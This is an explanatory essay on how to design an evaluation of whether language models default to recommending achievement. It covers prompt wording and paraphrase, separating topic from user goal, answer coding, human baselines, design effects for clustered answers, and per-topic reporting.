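Rewriting the whole question can change more than the presupposition. *SWAY* (2026), a study of how readily models agree with users, avoids this by adding one sentence to an otherwise identical prompt. After a story about a personal conflict, the user says either that the story's writer is in the wrong or that they aren't. A test could similarly end the neutral questions about achievement with "I want to get as far as I can" or "I want to be there for my family."

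*SWAY* also varies how certain the user sounds, from "maybe" to "certain". Similarly, *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) uses question templates that range from neutral to strongly presupposing. Testing hints of different strengths would show how strong a hint about family has to be before a model stops talking about accomplishment.

### Write several versions, because no wording is fully neutral

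The neutral questions in the table aren't perfectly neutral. "What should I do with the six weeks?" contains the word "do", which suggests activity more than rest. A version without it might be "I'll need six weeks to recover. Any thoughts?", but a model could reasonably reply by asking what the user wants to know.

Professional survey writers face the same problem. Pew Research Center's *What Makes Life Meaningful?* (2021) covers nearly 19,000 adults in 17 advanced economies. In 16 of them, Pew asked, "What aspects of your life do you currently find meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying?" This wording is close to neutral, but people often describe work as "fulfilling", and "satisfying" may steer them towards feelings. According to Focolare Media's *What gives meaning to your life?*, 38% of respondents mentioned family and children, and 25% mentioned occupation and career.

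An evaluator who uses only one wording can't separate that wording's slant from the model's tendency. If achievement leads consistently across several wordings that slant in different directions, no single word could explain the lead. This works only if the slants differ, which they wouldn't if every version contained "do".

People's answers can help measure a question's slant. If people talk about accomplishment much more in reply to one version of a question than to the others, that version probably favours accomplishment. Evaluators can then drop it or pair it with a version that has the opposite slant.

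Changing one part of a question at a time makes it easier to find which word affects the answer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) asks for the "best thing ever" in one word, then swaps "best" for "greatest", "ever" for "in the world", and rewords the request for brevity. Evaluators could do the same with questions about a good life, swapping between "go well", "worth living" and "satisfying". They could also vary whether the question is about the user or people in general.

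The exact phrasing may matter less than this suggests. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that different prompts mainly changed how strongly models expressed values, while each model was generally consistent about whether a value was encouraged or discouraged. But the prompts varied only the task framing, value definitions and response scale, not what the user seemed to want, so the result is little evidence of how models respond to questions that suggest a goal.

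Evaluators should average only versions of a question that have the same meaning. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes this a condition for treating prompts as interchangeable. Evaluators can average the neutral versions together, but including the goal-laden ones would reintroduce the confound the test is meant to remove.

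### Separate the topic from the user's goal

In real requests, people who ask about work often want to get ahead, so an answer that favours achievement could be a response to the topic or to the user's goal. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that separates two factors that occur together. A model is shown examples of a user choosing between AI assistants. For example, the user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that is fair. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. Predicting the first shows that the model followed the value, while predicting the second shows that it followed the style.

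Nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average. Self-improvement, the value in the study closest to growth, was among those they followed least. These results concern what models infer about a user, so they don't show which values the models themselves favour. A model could do badly on this test whether or not it favoured achievement by default.

The swap is still useful for testing achievement, and it doesn't need the examples that come before it. The evaluator only has to write all four combinations of topic and goal:

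| Topic | User wants to get ahead | User wants to be close to people |
|---|---|---|
| Work | "I want to run the department one day. What should I say to my boss?" | "I want to be home for dinner every night. What should I say to my boss?" |
| Family | "I want my daughter to make the national swimming team. How should we plan our weekends?" | "I want my daughter to enjoy our time together. How should we plan our weekends?" |

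The model is following the user's goal if it gives achievement answers mainly for the department and the swimming team, and responding to the topic if it gives them for both questions about the boss. The parent who wants to enjoy the weekend has given it neither reason to bring up achievement, so urging that parent to set milestones would be the clearest sign that the model favours achievement by default.

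Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested their materials on people. When told which value a user preferred, participants predicted the intended choice in 91% of 200 trials. In another 210 trials, they matched options to the right combination of value and style 98% of the time. A test for achievement needs a similar check that readers recognise the goal in each question.

### Record whether achievement is mentioned, placed first or recommended

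The models should answer in their own words, since a forced choice can create a ranking where there is hardly any preference. Coders, who may be people or language models, then record three separate things about achievement. These invented answers are all replies to the neutral question about recovering from an operation:

| Answer | Mentioned | Placed first | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rest, and let friends visit. Some people study for a qualification, but there's no need." | Yes | No | No |
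| "You may be tempted to get ahead at work. Please don't. Rest instead." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Rest for the first month. After that, finish the qualification you've put off." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Finish the qualification you've put off. See friends when you need a break." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Counting mentions would treat all four answers alike, although two of them advise against ambition or describe it as unnecessary. Coders should record care and growth the same way, so that learning the cello for pleasure doesn't count as achievement.

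Where possible, coders shouldn't see the question. Someone who has just read "How do I work out which job will get me furthest?" will expect an answer about ambition and may read ambition into it. Models often begin by restating the question, so evaluators may also have to cut the opening sentence. Whether an answer counts as an achievement default depends on what the user asked, but the evaluator knows which wording produced each answer and can add that information after the coding.

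Using several coders matters because scores can depend heavily on who does the coding. Messing examined a safety test in which three language models judged 141 answers. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Compared with one prompt and one judge, three of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. These figures come from one safety test, so Messing recommends a small pilot in each new case to find where the variation lies.

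Adding questions can't make up for having too few judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that if a judge systematically favours one model over another, only more judges will reduce the error. Asking the same judge again also has limited benefit. *Introducing HALC* (2025) found that averaging five rounds of coding was enough to make its accuracy measures fairly stable, but a judge that mistakes care for achievement could do so all five times.

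### Give people the same questions

People in the human baseline should also answer in their own words, and coders should receive their answers shuffled together with the models' answers. Pew's figures are a useful outside check, but they can't replace the baseline, because Pew asked people about their own lives. A model doesn't have a life of that kind, so the people and the models should all advise the same imagined user.

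Differences in length are likely to make the comparison unfair. If models' answers are 300 words long and people's are 40, the models' answers will include more mentions of everything, including achievement. A common word limit would help, and counts of recommendations should depend less on length than counts of mentions.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, asks evaluators to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under, and any differences between their test and the AI's. These requirements apply equally well to questions about a good life.

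Participants should also stay away from chatbots before and during the study. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people who had talked to a model reused its words and ideas when they wrote advice. A baseline from such people would partly measure the models, which could hide a real difference between people and models.

### Why 3,000 answers can be worth only 98

Suppose an evaluator writes 30 prompts and collects 100 answers to each. The 3,000 answers aren't independent, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that treating them as independent gives the wrong standard error.

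Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If m is 100 and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so 3,000 answers give an effective sample of 3,000 / 30.7, or about 98.

If 40% of the answers recommend achievement, treating all 3,000 as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The correct margin is about 9.7 points, so the true rate for questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

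The evaluator would learn much more by spreading the same 3,000 answers over more prompts:

| Prompts | Answers to each | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 30.7 | 98 |
| 300 | 10 | 3.7 | 811 |
| 600 | 5 | 2.2 | 1,364 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 3,000 |

Collecting more answers to the original 30 prompts would hardly help. As the number of answers per prompt, m, grows, the effective sample approaches the number of prompts divided by ρ, which is 30 / 0.3 = 100. Ten answers per prompt would give an effective sample of 81, and going from ten to 100 answers per prompt would add only 17.

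The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and measured correlations can be much higher. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a median correlation of 0.744 when models repeatedly attempted the same programming problems. At that level, the 3,000 answers would count as only about 40 independent ones. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 0.985 in a test of cultural values, with the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, set to zero. The thousands of answers from each model typically counted as about 227 independent ones, barely more than the number of scenarios.

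Lowering the temperature would make the answers more uniform, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. It may change the model's behaviour, and people would get different answers from those in the test. It is better to use the setting that users have.

Repeated answers still improve precision if the claim concerns only the 30 prompts in the test. They also make it possible to estimate ρ. To do this, Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three answers per prompt, and they suggest using most of the remaining budget for new problems.

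Paraphrases of one question are related too, so 600 prompts on 40 topics aren't 600 independent prompts. The 200 neutral prompts include five paraphrases for each topic, and each prompt gets five answers, so each answer shares its prompt with four others and only its topic with another 20. If the correlation is 0.3 between answers to the same prompt and 0.1 between answers to different paraphrases on the same topic, the design effect is 1 + (4 × 0.3) + (20 × 0.1) = 4.2. The 1,000 neutral answers then give about as much information as 238 independent ones. Using 200 topics with one wording each would raise that to 455, but the evaluator could no longer tell whether a result depended on the wording. A few paraphrases on many topics is probably the best compromise.

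*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, calculates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related answers instead of individual ones. In this design, each group should be a topic. Even methods that allow for grouping can be unreliable when there are few topics. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for small tests, including those with grouped questions.

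### Report each topic before any total

*GYROval* shows why a total score alone can't separate the effect of the questions from the model's own tendency. Didenko and colleagues wrote scenarios for every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight aspects of cultural values. Across 20 models, the average share of choices on the secular or "emancipative" side was 0.756 for family scenarios and 0.578 for work scenarios. Every theme covered the same aspects equally often, so an uneven mix of aspects can't explain the gap, but differences between the individual scenarios might. The share also varied with the models' role. It was 0.669 when they gave advice and 0.797 when they judged someone else's behaviour, so a test for achievement should keep the role the same throughout.

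Didenko and colleagues had no human baseline, so they can't tell whether people would show the same gap between family and work. With a baseline, the rates for each topic and wording can distinguish several explanations. In this invented example, each figure is the share of answers that recommend achievement:

| | Careers, neutral | Other topics, goal-laden | Other topics, neutral | Other topics, care-laden |
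|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 60% | 15% | 5% |
| Model with a disposition | 65% | 65% | 55% | 50% |
| Model showing only a question effect | 55% | 60% | 15% | 5% |
| Model showing both | 75% | 80% | 35% | 20% |
| Model that pushes achievement only on careers | 80% | 60% | 15% | 5% |
| Model that readily adopts users' goals | 55% | 90% | 15% | 0% |

Evidence for a disposition comes mainly from the last two columns, where users haven't asked about achievement. A model with a strong disposition recommends achievement in those columns almost as often as it does on careers. If a model shows both effects, its rate changes with the question but stays above the human rate in every column. To count as evidence of a disposition, the rates would have to be high across most of the other topics, since a very high rate on one of them could raise the average.

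If a model's rates match people's, the questions are enough to explain why it recommends achievement more in one column than in another. The model may still have a disposition that people share. For example, if both recommended achievement in half of their answers about illness and friendship, the model would meet the definition of a disposition without being more ambitious than its users.

A model that readily adopts users' goals would look very ambitious in a test that used only questions that emphasise goals. Including questions that emphasise care would show that it is only following the user.

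Evaluators should decide in advance how large a difference from people would count, because real results will be less clear-cut than these. Suppose a model recommends achievement in 22% of its answers to neutral questions on other topics, compared with 15% for people. Even if all 30 prompts in the small test were neutral questions like these, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so the result would be compatible with no difference. With an effective sample of 1,364, the margin would be about 2 points, and 22% would be good evidence that the model recommends achievement more often than people do.
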